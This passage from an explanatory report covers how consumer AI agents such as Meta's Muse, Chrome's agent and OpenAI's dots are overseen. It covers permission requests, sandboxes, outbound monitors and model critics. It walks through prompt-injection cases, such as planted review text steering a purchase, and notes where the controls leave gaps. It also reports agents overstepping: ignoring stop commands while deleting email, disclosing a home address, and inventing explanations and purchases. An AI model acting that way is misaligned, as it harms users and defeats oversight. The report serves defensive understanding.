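Logs let users check afterwards what an agent did. According to Meta, Muse shows people an audit trail of everything it has done and plans to do. The list of plans is more useful for preventing harm, since a user who saw a pickup scheduled for that night could have cancelled it. But Robb would have had to open the list in time, and people hand errands to an agent so they can stop thinking about them.

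A log is also the remedy for invented explanations, provided that the surrounding software writes it. The software can record each tool request as it carries it out, so the record does not depend on how the model later describes the request. Such a log would show which messages Muse sent to the buyer and when, but not whether Robb wanted them sent.

Logs are most valuable when the user can reverse the action. Yue could look for deleted emails in the trash folder if her agent had not emptied it. A user cannot take back an address once an agent has shared it with a stranger.

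### How programmers respond to approval requests

The best recent evidence on how people handle an agent's requests for permission comes from Anthropic's Claude Code. At release, it could read files freely but needed approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Users approved about 93% of the requests. Within weeks, Anthropic noticed approval fatigue, in which people gave each request less attention as they saw more of them.

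The 93% figure alone does not prove that users are inattentive. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. A careful user might refuse nine of the harmful ones, plus 61 harmless ones after changing their mind about the task. A careless user might refuse 70 at random. Both approve 93%, but the careful user lets one harmful action through and the careless user about nine. To distinguish them, a company would have to measure how often people approve requests they should have refused, for example by including test requests that any attentive user would refuse and that do no harm if approved.

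Anthropic responded by reducing the number of permission requests. It put technical limits on Claude Code so that the agent could read files and change those in its own workspace, but could use the network only if the user allowed it. Requests fell by 84%. If a programmer spends five minutes a day on 100 requests, each gets three seconds. If the same five minutes is spent on 16 requests, each gets almost 19 seconds. But people may not use the extra time that way, and the 84% figure doesn't measure whether they made better decisions about the remaining requests.

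Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They had largely switched from checking each step in advance to watching for signs that the agent was going wrong. Anthropic considers this approach natural but fallible. It depends on users being skilled and attentive enough to notice problems, which becomes harder as agents write more complicated commands or work in groups.

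Anthropic has also automated some approvals through an auto mode, in which Claude Code approves safer actions itself. Repeated requests don't make the software inattentive, as they can a person, but the system catches only about 83% of overeager actions before they take effect.

### Would consumers do the same?

Anthropic thought it reasonable to ask Claude Code's users for permission because most are programmers, who can read a command and often know what it will do. It designed Claude Cowork differently because it did not expect office workers to judge technical commands. By this reasoning, consumers would be even worse at judging requests than the programmers who approved 93% of them.

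But consumers mostly face different questions, such as "Send this message to your landlord?" Answering that requires no technical knowledge, and nobody is better placed to do it than the user. A consumer agent may also ask only a few times a day, whereas a programming agent can ask many times an hour, so fatigue could set in more slowly. Both advantages shrink if the request is vague. The request "Allow Muse to reply to Marketplace messages?" misled Robb even though it was in plain English.

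Experienced programmers who approve an agent's actions automatically partly make up for it by watching the agent and interrupting it. This will be much harder for consumers. Muse keeps working after its user closes the app, and Yue could not stop her agent from her phone even though she noticed the problem while it was happening. A consumer who approves everything automatically may have no later chance to catch a mistake.

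Comparable figures for Muse, dots and Tasks do not appear to be public. Older studies of phones and browsers give some idea of how ordinary people respond to security messages. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to an app's permission requests during installation, and that only 3% of those surveyed could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant. Those requests appeared before people had used the app, much like the one Robb answered when he connected Muse.

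Design can make a large difference, though. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, studied millions of real browser warnings. People clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's. In both browsers, they clicked past less than a quarter of warnings about malicious software and phishing. The two browsers had different users as well as different warnings, so design may not explain the whole gap. Still, the results suggest that many people heed a warning that is rare, specific and about a serious danger, rather than approving anything put in front of them.

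### Asking every time or asking less often

The case for asking every time is that developers cannot foresee which actions will matter. Meta presumably did not expect a routine reply to bring a stranger to a user's door at night. A permission request before each message would have given Robb a chance to stop it, even if nobody had classified the message as dangerous. New users would also learn how their agent behaves before trusting it with more.

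However, constant requests for approval take away much of the agent's value. A seller who has to approve every reply might as well write the replies, and a buyer who writes at midnight gets no answer until morning. If users pay less attention as requests multiply, asking more often may also stop fewer serious mistakes.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on attention. Suppose an agent takes 40 actions a day, of which 35 are routine, such as filing a newsletter, and five are consequential, such as making a payment or giving out an address. One in 100 actions of each kind is wrong. A routine mistake costs $2 to fix and a consequential one costs $200. Over 100 days, the agent makes 35 routine mistakes and five consequential ones.

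| Invented policy | Mistakes the user catches | Mistakes that get through | Cost over 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about everything; user stays attentive | 90% | 4 | $107 |
| Asks about everything; user grows tired | 40% | 24 | $642 |
| Asks only about consequential actions | 90% of the consequential ones | 35.5 | $170 |

If users stay attentive, asking permission for every action is the safest policy, though they have to answer 4,000 requests instead of 500. If they grow tired, asking selectively leads to far less damage, even though more mistakes get through, because nearly all of those mistakes are minor. Anthropic's experience suggests that many users grow tired.

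The selective policy can also fail, because the developer may put an action in the wrong group. If the agent treated one in five consequential actions as routine, the cost would rise from $170 to $350. That is still well below the $642 cost of asking a tired user about everything, which would become the better choice only if about half of the consequential actions were in the wrong group. But an average dollar cost is a poor measure of some mistakes. For a person hiding from a violent former partner, the harm from a single disclosed address could outweigh the benefit of any number of routine tasks done correctly, so that person has good reason to want the agent to ask every time.

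For most people, the evidence favours agents that ask permission less often and decide when to ask by what an action would do, as well as by its type. Even xAI's sensible list has "sending messages" as a single entry, so an agent that followed it strictly would ask before telling a buyer that the keyboard was still available. Robb thought that permission to answer enquiries should be separate from permission to invite someone over. An agent's software could make that distinction by sending routine answers under a standing permission and stopping for approval when a message accepts an offer, sets a meeting or contains a saved address.

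According to Robb, Meta intends to make the Marketplace permission request clearer. This should help new users understand what they are allowing. It will do less for people who chose "always allow" months earlier and have forgotten. A fresh request just before their address is sent would protect them better.

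## Limiting what a hijacked or mistaken agent can do

Approval requests don't protect users who have stopped reading them, and an attacker who keeps rewording an attack can get past an agent's training. Meta, Google and OpenAI therefore build their agents on a principle from ordinary computer security. They assume that an agent will sometimes go wrong, and they limit the damage it can do.

*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) says Meta designed Muse to "assume the agent may be under attack and limit the potential damage". *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) says the model that plans Chrome's actions is "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection, and that Google tries to make attacks difficult and costly. OpenAI makes much the same point by comparing an agent to a customer-service worker whose employer caps the refunds they can give.

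In the expected-loss formula, training reduces the chance of failure, while limits reduce the damage a failure can do. The hypothetical agent that used websites and paid by card had an expected loss of $2,000 a year. If limits cut its worst loss from $10,000 to $1,000, the expected loss falls to $200. Cutting the failure rate to a tenth would also bring it to $200, but a limit works whether the agent misread an instruction, lost an instruction or obeyed an attacker.

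Some limits are fixed rules that ordinary software applies the same way every time. A rule against opening banking sites without permission holds no matter how persuasive the attacker's text is, but it won't cover any bank the programmers left off their list. Other limits rely on a second AI model to judge what the first is trying to do. The second model can handle cases that no programmer foresaw, but it can also misjudge them.

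### A separate computer for each Muse user

Each Muse user gets a separate virtual machine on Meta's servers, which stores the user's files and the credentials for connected services. Meta designed it to be unreachable by other users' agents, so a hijacked Muse should be able to harm only its own user and the people that user deals with. A flaw in the software that enforces this separation could break it. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports a flaw that could have let a user into sensitive internal Meta databases.

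The agent's loop software, its tools and the user's working files are kept in an inner compartment of the machine, which Sheasha calls the runtime cell. The machine's operating system, Linux, gives the cell its own file system and network connection, and blocks some of the requests that programs can normally make. An administrator inside the cell has only an ordinary user's rights outside it. An attacker who took over the cell completely would still need to find another flaw to reach the rest of the machine.

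Meta keeps its security services outside the cell because it expects the cell to process untrusted text. These services include the credential store and the models and classifiers that check the main language model's inputs and outputs for prompt injections and other threats. The classifiers can make mistakes, but a hijacked agent should not be able to switch them off.

Muse's web browser and language model both run outside the user's cloud machine, according to XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026, in Japanese). The browser has its own virtual environment, where the agent can operate a page but can't run arbitrary code. The user machines that outsiders have examined had two virtual processors, about 8 GB of memory and no visible graphics processor, which is enough to handle files and run programs but not to run a large model.

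Rohan Adwankar examined one of these machines and found that a system update replaced it with a new one and reattached the same storage. Such a replacement should remove any changes an attacker had made to the system software, but text planted in the user's saved files would presumably survive.

### Passwords and card numbers that Muse cannot see

Keeping passwords out of a model's input prevents a hijacked agent from revealing them. When users give Muse a password or type one into its browser, the software puts it in secure storage. Muse can then log in with the password, but the model does not receive it.

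OpenClaw's documentation describes an optional feature that gives the agent a stand-in for a credential, a string of characters that is useless on its own. When the agent sends a request to the service that the credential belongs to, a separate program replaces the stand-in with the real credential. A request to any other address carries only the stand-in.

This prevents an attacker from copying a password and using it later from another computer. It doesn't stop a hijacked agent from misusing the account while connected. OpenClaw's documentation says hidden credentials do not protect other private data or "prevent misuse of an authorized service". A permitted service can also return a credential in a reply, where the agent can read it, so the user still has to trust the service.

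Muse treats card numbers in a similar way. It can pay through Stripe's Link service, which issues a card number that works only once. The real number stays hidden, so a shop with careless security can't leak it. But the one-time number doesn't protect against a bad purchase. If planted text leads Muse to buy the wrong thing and the user approves, Link will still pay for it.

### The Sentinel

Everything Muse sends out goes through the Sentinel, a program that runs on the user's virtual machine but outside the agent's cell. The Sentinel is an outbound control, meaning that it checks what an agent may send and where. It can allow an action, block it or ask the user, Axios reports. It looks for an existing policy that authorises the action and asks the user if it finds none, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026).

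A fixed rule sends actions through the Sentinel, and Sheasha says the agent cannot override it. The Sentinel's decisions may be less predictable. Ordinary software could match an action to a saved policy, but Meta calls the Sentinel an "agent", which suggests that a model makes at least some of the decisions.

The Sentinel's protection also depends on the policies it applies. It can protect users from actions they never permitted, but not from a permission that was broader than they realised. Matt Robb's "always allow" for Marketplace messages presumably counted as one of these policies. If so, the Sentinel would have let through the message containing his home address.

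### One purchase, from request to payment

Suppose a user asks Muse to buy a water filter for no more than $40, from a shop where the user already has an account. The phone sends the message over a secure connection to the user's virtual machine. The loop software in the cell passes it to the language model, and the separate classifiers inspect the text going to and from the model. The model requests a visit to the shop's website. The Sentinel allows this, and the browser opens the page in its own virtual environment.

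The text of the shop's page now enters the model's input, so an outsider could be influencing everything the agent does after this. Muse finds a filter for $32 and asks to log in. The software supplies the saved password without showing it to the model. At checkout, the Sentinel finds no policy that covers the purchase, so an approval request appears on the user's phone. After the user approves, Link issues a one-time card number and the shop charges $32 to it. Muse's audit trail then lists the purchase.

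Suppose someone has planted instructions in a customer review on the same page. Instructions to reveal the password or the real card number would fail because the model has neither. Instructions to send the user's emails to an unfamiliar address would reach the Sentinel, which should find no policy allowing this and either block the message or ask the user.

A more modest attack could succeed. If the review steered Muse to a worse $39 filter made by the reviewer's company, the shop and price would match the user's request. The approval request would describe the purchase correctly, and the user would need to know something about water filters to object.

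The Sentinel would also do little to help if the planted text led Muse to delete the user's saved files, because a deletion sends nothing out of the machine. The main remedy is backups, and XenoSpectrum reports that Meta backs up users' data continuously.

### How Chrome checks each action

Hiding passwords from an agent helps less when the browser is already logged in to the user's bank, mailbox and employer's systems. A hijacked agent could still copy private information from one site to another. Google's design for Chrome therefore focuses on what the agent does within websites.

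A second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews every action the planning model proposes before Chrome carries it out. The Critic decides only whether the action serves the user's stated goal. If the user asked for a T-shirt, the Critic should approve adding one to the shopping cart and reject a visit to the user's mailbox. When the Critic rejects an action, the planning model must propose a different one, and after repeated failures it can return the task to the user.

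The Critic receives a description of the action but not the web page, so text planted on the page can't reach it directly. This makes it much harder to manipulate than the planning model. An attacker can still influence it indirectly, because a hijacked planning model could propose harmful actions that look like part of the task. The Critic also lacks the information to catch a false fact, so it would approve the hotel that wrongly promises free parking, just as the user would.

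Google combines the Critic with lists of websites for each task. The agent can only view sites on the read-only list, but it can also click and type on sites on the read-writable list. An agent buying ingredients for a recipe might have the recipe site on the first list and a grocery shop on the second. The user's bank would be on neither, so Chrome would not pass its pages to the model even if the user were logged in. The same rule keeps out advertisements and other material that unrelated sites insert into a page.

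When the planning model proposes visiting a new site, a separate check decides whether the site is relevant to the task. This check uses a variant of the Critic, which is also a model, so it can admit a site it should have refused. Once the lists of allowed sites exist, the browser's ordinary software can enforce them as a fixed rule.

The lists don't restrict what the agent does among the sites it may use. If a task needs both the user's webmail and a discussion forum, the lists would allow the agent to read private messages in the webmail and post them on the forum. The Critic may flag the post as not serving the user's goal.

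Chrome's lists last for one session, whereas a standing permission in Muse lasts until the user withdraws it. A seller who lets Chrome's agent answer buyers today therefore hasn't given it permission to do so next month. However, Chrome has to determine which sites are relevant again for every task, and each time it could block a useful site or allow a dangerous one.

Google built this in stages. The first version, in December 2025, used only the read-writable list, so it limited where the agent could act but not what it could read. Parker said Google needed to see how the limits affected people's tasks before tightening them.

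Chrome also asks the user to confirm some steps, some more reliably than others. It asks before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banking and medical sites, and before the agent signs in with a saved password. For purchases, messages and other consequential actions, Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause", because the software must first recognise that an action is consequential.

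### OpenAI's checks on actions and links

OpenAI gives each dot its own computer and puts a separate check between the dot's decision and the action. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* lists action review, approvals and limits on access among the controls, and users can add Custom Rules. Checking an action against a rule in everyday language, such as "never agree to a pickup without asking me", presumably takes a model, because software that only matched words would miss a message that said "come round at eight". A model is more likely to recognise that message as agreeing to a pickup, but it can still misjudge it.

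OpenAI follows a similar plan for the always-on agents it runs internally, including OpenClaw. It keeps trusted services outside the area where those agents work, reviews their actions automatically and gives them their own identities. Microsoft's *Security overview* describes one service that manages credentials and another that checks all outbound requests. Unlike Meta, which keeps Muse's tools and loop in the same cell, Microsoft runs an agent's tools in a different compartment from the software that runs the loop. Malicious code that got into the tools would therefore have to cross another barrier before it could alter the loop.

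Another OpenAI check, Safe Url, guards against leaks of private text in web addresses, which users would rarely notice. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted websites would not solve the problem. Many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses, so a request that starts at a trusted site can end at an attacker's. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings, and people would learn to click through them.

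OpenAI checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation. A separate program, which has no access to users' conversations or accounts, explores the public web much as a search engine does and records the addresses it finds. If the agent tries to open an address that is already in this record, the address existed independently of the user's conversation and is unlikely to contain the user's data. If the address is not there, the agent has to look for another source or the user gets a warning that the link may share information from the conversation.

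This rule is fixed, so an attacker cannot get around it by persuading the model. It hinders access to pages that no search engine would find, such as a friend's private photo album or a personal booking link. It also covers only what the address contains, and the visit itself can still reveal something. For example, a clinic that receives a request for its public page about a particular disease learns that someone is interested in that disease. OpenAI adds that a page may be misleading or contain planted instructions even if its address passes the check. Chrome similarly restricts addresses written by the model to known public ones.

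### Giving up functions for safety

Some users may prefer a less capable agent. In February 2026, OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people attackers are especially likely to target, such as executives. It disables or restricts the ChatGPT functions that could leak data to outsiders. For instance, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI offered the mode to organisations first and planned to extend it to consumers.

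Stored pages can also contain planted text, so an attacker could still distort ChatGPT's answers. Lockdown Mode is meant to stop the data theft that might follow. It removes functions by fixed rule, so its protection doesn't depend on a model recognising the attack. These restrictions make an agent much less useful for running errands. A stored copy of an airline's page can't show which seats are left tonight, and the agent can't book one without contacting the airline.

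OpenAI announced "Elevated Risk" labels at the same time. They mark network-related functions with dangers, most often prompt injection, that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* gives the example of Codex, its programming agent, which developers can allow to use the internet. The settings page shows the label and explains what internet access would change, what the risks are and when it is appropriate. OpenAI may remove the label once it judges that safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

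The label warns users about a danger but leaves the choice to them and doesn't block anything, so it has the same weakness as any other warning. It also marks a legal difference, because OpenAI offers these functions without the standard warranties that cover its finished services.

| Part | Fixed rule or model | Harm it limits | What the user gives up | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
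| Virtual machine per user (Muse) | Fixed | One hijacked agent reaching other people's data | Little | Everything in the user's own machine and accounts |
| Inner cell (Muse) | Fixed | Takeover of the credential store and safety checks | Some technical functions | Damage to files inside the cell |
| Hidden credentials (Muse, Chrome) | Fixed | Theft of passwords | Little | Misuse of the account while connected |
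| One-time card (Muse) | Fixed | Reuse of a leaked card number | Little | A bad purchase |
| Sentinel (Muse) | Fixed route; decisions probably mixed | Sending data or taking actions without permission | Time spent waiting and approving | Whatever an existing policy allows |
| User Alignment Critic (Chrome) | Model | Actions that don't serve the user's goal | Some useful actions wrongly rejected | False facts; harmful actions that seem to fit |
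| Site lists (Chrome) | Model chooses sites; browser enforces | Leaks to and from unrelated sites | Sites wrongly left off the list | Misuse of the listed sites |
| Check before acting (dots) | Probably a model, at least in part | Actions outside the user's rules | Some delay | Rules the user didn't think of |
| Safe Url (OpenAI) | Fixed | Private text hidden in a web address | Easy access to private or new pages | Leaks by other routes; misleading pages |
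| Lockdown Mode (OpenAI) | Fixed | Theft of data through live connections | Live browsing and other functions | Distorted answers |

### Harm within the permitted area

The hardest case for all these designs is an agent that misuses something it is allowed to use. *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem* (James, 2026) describes asking Muse to archive every file it could see and send the archive to a connected Google Drive account. Muse did so. The archive was 6.8 GB when unpacked and appeared to include system files, Meta's internal documentation, memory files, logs, and key files of a kind used to log in to other computers.

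James had requested the transfer, so it was not a theft, and it did not demonstrate an escape from Muse's inner cell. But data can leave the cell through a connected service even when the cell works as designed. A control on destinations would have allowed the transfer to Google Drive. To stop a hijacked agent from making the same transfer, a check would have to detect that the amount or kind of data was unusual, or that nobody had requested the transfer. Chrome's Critic tries to detect unrequested actions by comparing every action with the user's goal.

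Developers could reduce this risk with narrower permissions within each service. An agent that files receipts in Google Drive needs to add documents to one folder, but rarely needs to upload several gigabytes or share a folder with a stranger. A fixed limit on upload size would not inconvenience most users, but it would do little to protect a single valuable page, such as a passport scan.

Outbound controls may also fail to stop destructive actions. Summer Yue's agent deleted emails in a mailbox that it had permission to tidy. An outbound control might have checked each deletion request on its way to the email provider, but the requests involved an approved service and an approved kind of action. Limits on time and quantity could help. A rule that the agent may delete no more than 20 messages without asking would have interrupted the task early, whatever had happened to the instruction in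 the model's input.

These limits can also fail. ReLeak found that an outbound block described in Microsoft's documentation did not work. Both Meta and Google pay outsiders to find such errors. Meta offers up to $300,000 for a valid report on Muse, including up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user. In 2025, Google offered up to $20,000 for breaches of the security boundaries around Chrome's agent. Meta's larger sum gives researchers a stronger reason to report a flaw instead of selling it, but it doesn't show that Muse is safer.

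### Treating the model as an insider

Companies have long had to guard against insider risk, the danger from people who already have access. It includes honest mistakes and stolen accounts as well as dishonest employees. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat advanced AI models as powerful insiders that might err or be compromised. He also wants an authorised person always to be able to stop a model mid-task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*.

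The comparison suits the designs described above. A company can cap the payments an employee makes alone without deciding whether the employee is careless, deceived or corrupt. Site lists, one-time cards and pre-action checks likewise work even if no one knows what has gone wrong with the agent. The Binance theft gives the comparison some support, since the attackers used an internal AI tool that already had access they lacked.

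Treating an agent as an insider suits a household less well. A large company has security staff who review unusual activity and can suspend an account at any hour. A Muse user has the Sentinel, which Meta wrote, and an audit trail they may never open. Most of the supervision therefore falls to the company that supplied the agent.

Whether a user can stop an agent also depends on where the stop command goes. When Yue typed orders to stop, they entered the model's input as more text, and the agent carried on. A dependable stop control has to act on the software around the model, ending the loop and refusing further tool requests. Chrome lets users watch a log of the agent's steps and pause or take over at any time, which works well for someone sitting at the computer but is much less useful when an agent works overnight.

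### What the company itself can see

None of these limits keeps a user's data from the company that runs the agent. Meta's policies forbid its staff to look inside a user's virtual machine, but David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs told Wired that the company technically could, SiliconANGLE reports. Muse also has to send text out of the machine to the language model to get a response, and it sends Meta technical data about how the system is running. Axios reports that, by default, Meta can use queries sent to its models, though users can turn this off.

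Meta has promised a stronger version, Muse Confidential VM, which would encrypt the whole virtual machine, including the user's data and conversations, with a key that only the user holds. The machine would run in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the computer's operator cannot read it. At the September launch, Meta said this version would arrive "later this year". Meta had not released it by early October, and it is unclear whether it has since.

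Meta has experience with confidential computing. Its *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) announced a system for handling WhatsApp messages with AI in an environment that neither Meta nor WhatsApp could see into, and promised that independent researchers would be able to verify it. Meta later applied confidential computing to a chatbot feature, Incognito Chat. *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat* considers the architecture sound but lists gaps. The graphics processors' memory and the connections between the processors were not yet encrypted, and Meta had only partly kept its promises to let outside researchers inspect the system. Exploiting the technical gaps would take a sophisticated attack, whereas without such protection an employee with the right database password could read the conversations.

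Muse would be harder to protect in this way than a chatbot. Its language model runs outside the user's virtual machine, so encrypting that machine would not be enough if Meta could read the same text on the servers that run the model. Muse also works while its user is asleep, so the protected machine would need a way to use the data without the user unlocking it, and Meta would have to be unable to get at the data the same way.

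Encryption of this kind would not make Muse harder to hijack, because the agent has to read the user's mail in decrypted form, including any text an attacker has planted there. It could also make attacks harder to detect, because a company that cannot see what its agents are doing cannot easily notice the same malicious message arriving in thousands of mailboxes. OpenAI has begun to work on this conflict between privacy and monitoring for its business customers. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) describes an August preview of Private Safety Processing, which is meant to let OpenAI monitor for risky activity while discarding customers' data immediately after processing.

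## Who decides what agents may reach

The company that makes an agent sets limits on it, but other organisations also control what it can reach. Apple decides what programs can do on a Mac, shops decide whether to allow agents on their websites, and courts and regulators can sometimes overrule both. Several companies that control access also offer their own agents or assistants, including Apple with Siri, Google with Gemini and Amazon with Alexa+, so a restriction that protects users may also hold back a competitor.

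### The dispute over Muse and Messages

In September 2026, Muse asked the columnist Jason Aten about a conversation he was having in Apple's Messages app, which started a dispute over whether it had read his messages without permission. According to The Verge, quoted in *Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (Tsai, 2026), Muse told Aten that it had seen "the notification previews, not your message history", but had no good answer when he asked how it was getting the previews.

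Meta's Andy Stone replied that the Messages integration is entirely opt-in, according to *Журналіст припустив, що Muse читає особисті повідомлення користувача без дозволу* (Сизов, 2026, in Ukrainian). David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs gave a more technical answer, reported in *Meta否认AI智能体Muse未经许可读取用户私信* (凤凰网, 2026, in Chinese). A user first has to grant Muse Full Disk Access, the Mac setting that lifts most of the barriers between programs. Muse sends the user to Apple's settings to confirm this, then restarts. Only then can the user choose how much of Messages Muse may read. Singleton said even a bug in Muse could not bypass these protections, because macOS enforces its own block. Aten reported that Full Disk Access was off at the time.

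Manton Reece's tests support Singleton on the message database, but they don't cover every way a program could read messages. For example, a program with permission to view the screen could read a message preview while it was displayed. There is no evidence that Muse did this, and how it knew about the conversation remains unexplained.

Meta employees have since made similar complaints. *'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Reuters report on internal posts in which employees described Muse reading Signal chats, posting bank balances and inventing purchases. Meta called these isolated incidents. The posts make Aten's experience look less unusual, but they don't show whether Muse bypassed a permission or used one that was broader than the user realised, as it did with Matt Robb's address.

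Reece doubts that technical evidence will reassure people, because of Meta's history of privacy violations. A few days before Meta's denial, a New Mexico jury had found that the company misled users about how it handled their data, in a case that grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Users who do not trust what Meta says need a limit that Meta does not control, which only Apple can supply on a Mac.

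Outsiders also pose a risk. Mac security researcher Patrick Wardle found that a program already running on a Mac could change an undocumented Muse setting and redirect the user's dictation to an attacker's server. According to a summary by the security company Malwarebytes, which Tsai quotes, the attacker could capture spoken requests and obtain the token for the victim's Muse account. Malicious software without access to the user's mail could therefore try to reach it through an agent that has access.

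### Apple's new limits on the Mac

Apple announced on 2 October that it would tighten Full Disk Access, citing AI agents as the reason (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*). Apple said people would still be able to grant this "extraordinary level of access", but only through "very explicit user action".

Apple also said that Full Disk Access bypasses the Mac's usual controls so that backup apps can work. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, called that "nonsense". Only a handful of the apps with this access on his MacBook made backups. The others included launchers, a news reader, Apple's own image editor Pixelmator Pro and a football game from Apple's subscription service. Voorhees agreed that agents are dangerous without sensible limits on their access to data, but he worried that Apple might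 go further and reserve the setting for certain kinds of app, which would damage ordinary tools that have nothing to do with AI.

Apple showed more of its plan on 16 November, in a test version of macOS 27.3. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) reports that Apple is splitting the "Device Control and Data Access" switch in two. In macOS 27.2, that single switch lets an app view and send email, edit contacts and photos, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app. "Accessibility" is for assistive technologies, such as software for people who can't use a mouse, and developers need Apple's authorisation to use it. "System & App Protection Override" is for apps that automate work in other apps, including agents.

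Under the second setting, users can choose which apps an agent may control, such as Mail but not Messages. This addresses much of the problem with the old switch, which gave an agent that needed one app access to all of them. Apple is also adding an option to make an app ask every time it needs access, and an indicator that appears while one app is controlling another. If the indicator works reliably, a user in Aten's position would have better evidence than the agent's own explanation.

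The test version is harder to use than this description suggests. Michael Tsai, a Mac software developer, could not find the list of requesting apps that Apple had promised (Tsai, 2026, *System & App Protection Override*). He had to add an app by hand and then either pick the programs it could control or choose "Override System Protections". The second option opens a very large dialog with many red OK buttons and grants control of the entire Mac. It appeared to grant Full Disk Access too but apparently did not, although an app that controls other apps can get some of the same data through them. If a professional developer can't tell what a permission covers, most users won't be able to either. Apple can still change the design before release.

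The new controls apply to any app that requests this kind of access, which counts against the suspicion that Apple designed them to hurt a particular rival. But Apple both sets the rules and makes Siri. A Mac user could compare Siri fairly with a rival agent only if Siri had to request the same permissions, with equally alarming warnings, before it read mail or worked in another company's app.

### Gemini on the Mac

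Three days after Apple released the test version, Google gave Gemini subscribers a feature that needs this kind of access. *AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control* (Cross, 2026) reports that Gemini can click through menus, fill in forms, and work across Mac apps, local files and browsers. It works in a separate background window with a live preview, and the user can pause or stop it. Cross thinks the timing of Apple's release was no coincidence. However, Apple had announced its plans seven weeks earlier, during the argument over Muse, so it had enough reason to act regardless of Google.

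Google warns in its documentation that Gemini can read multi-factor authentication codes, which many services send to confirm a login. These codes protect an account whose password has leaked, because a thief would also need the owner's phone or messages. If Gemini has access to the app where the codes arrive, an attacker who hijacks Gemini could get them too. Google also warns that instructions planted in one app could trigger actions in any other app Gemini can use, and that code editors and other developer tools are riskier than most.

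Both companies now let users grant access app by app. Google asks which apps Gemini may use and seeks confirmation before sensitive steps. Apple's setting would enforce a similar choice from outside Google's software, so a fault in that software would not switch it off. This makes Apple's control the more dependable of the two. Neither control limits what a hijacked Gemini does in the apps the user has approved. Google's "always allow" option carries over from one task to the next, so an agent's access can grow through a series of small approvals.

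### Amazon's case against Perplexity

A website's owner may object to an agent even when it has permission from the user and the operating system. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose built-in agent can shop on Amazon in a customer's account. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law. The federal act forbids obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation.

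Amazon complained that Comet sent sensitive data to Perplexity's servers and did not disclose when its agent was shopping for someone. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted an "alarming expansion" of a law that Congress had aimed at the digital equivalent of breaking and entering, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026). Perplexity also likened the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at a checkout. Amazon answered that a browser only displays pages, and that Perplexity itself had compared the Assistant to an efficient human shopper.

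Amazon initially won when a federal district court in California issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026. Such an injunction is a temporary order made before trial when one side seems likely to win. The court found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation (The Fashion Law, *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*). The lawyer Kieran McCarthy called the decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to agents, and repeated the criticism in August (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

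The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled the injunction on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on which computer contacts Amazon. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet runs on the customer's own computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser does. When the customer asks the Assistant to find something, it sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions on where to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

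The act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. The judges read "whoever" as meaning a person and classed the Assistant as a tool. They reasoned that accessing a computer means entering it, and that Perplexity does not enter Amazon's servers merely by exchanging screenshots and instructions with the customer. The customer was therefore accessing Amazon with the tool's help. The California claim failed for the same reason. The court did not decide whether the Assistant was more like Safari or a human shopper.

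The appeals court also considered the public interest and found that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had made the technical argument about servers in a brief to the court and welcomed the result. Civil-liberties lawyers at the Knight First Amendment Institute, who had joined the American Civil Liberties Union in opposing Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, also welcomed it in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

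Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the case returned to the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 21 September Amazon was accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers do. Amazon has yet to prove this, but it could matter a great deal because the August ruling started from an account of what those servers do.

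### When the user agrees and the site objects

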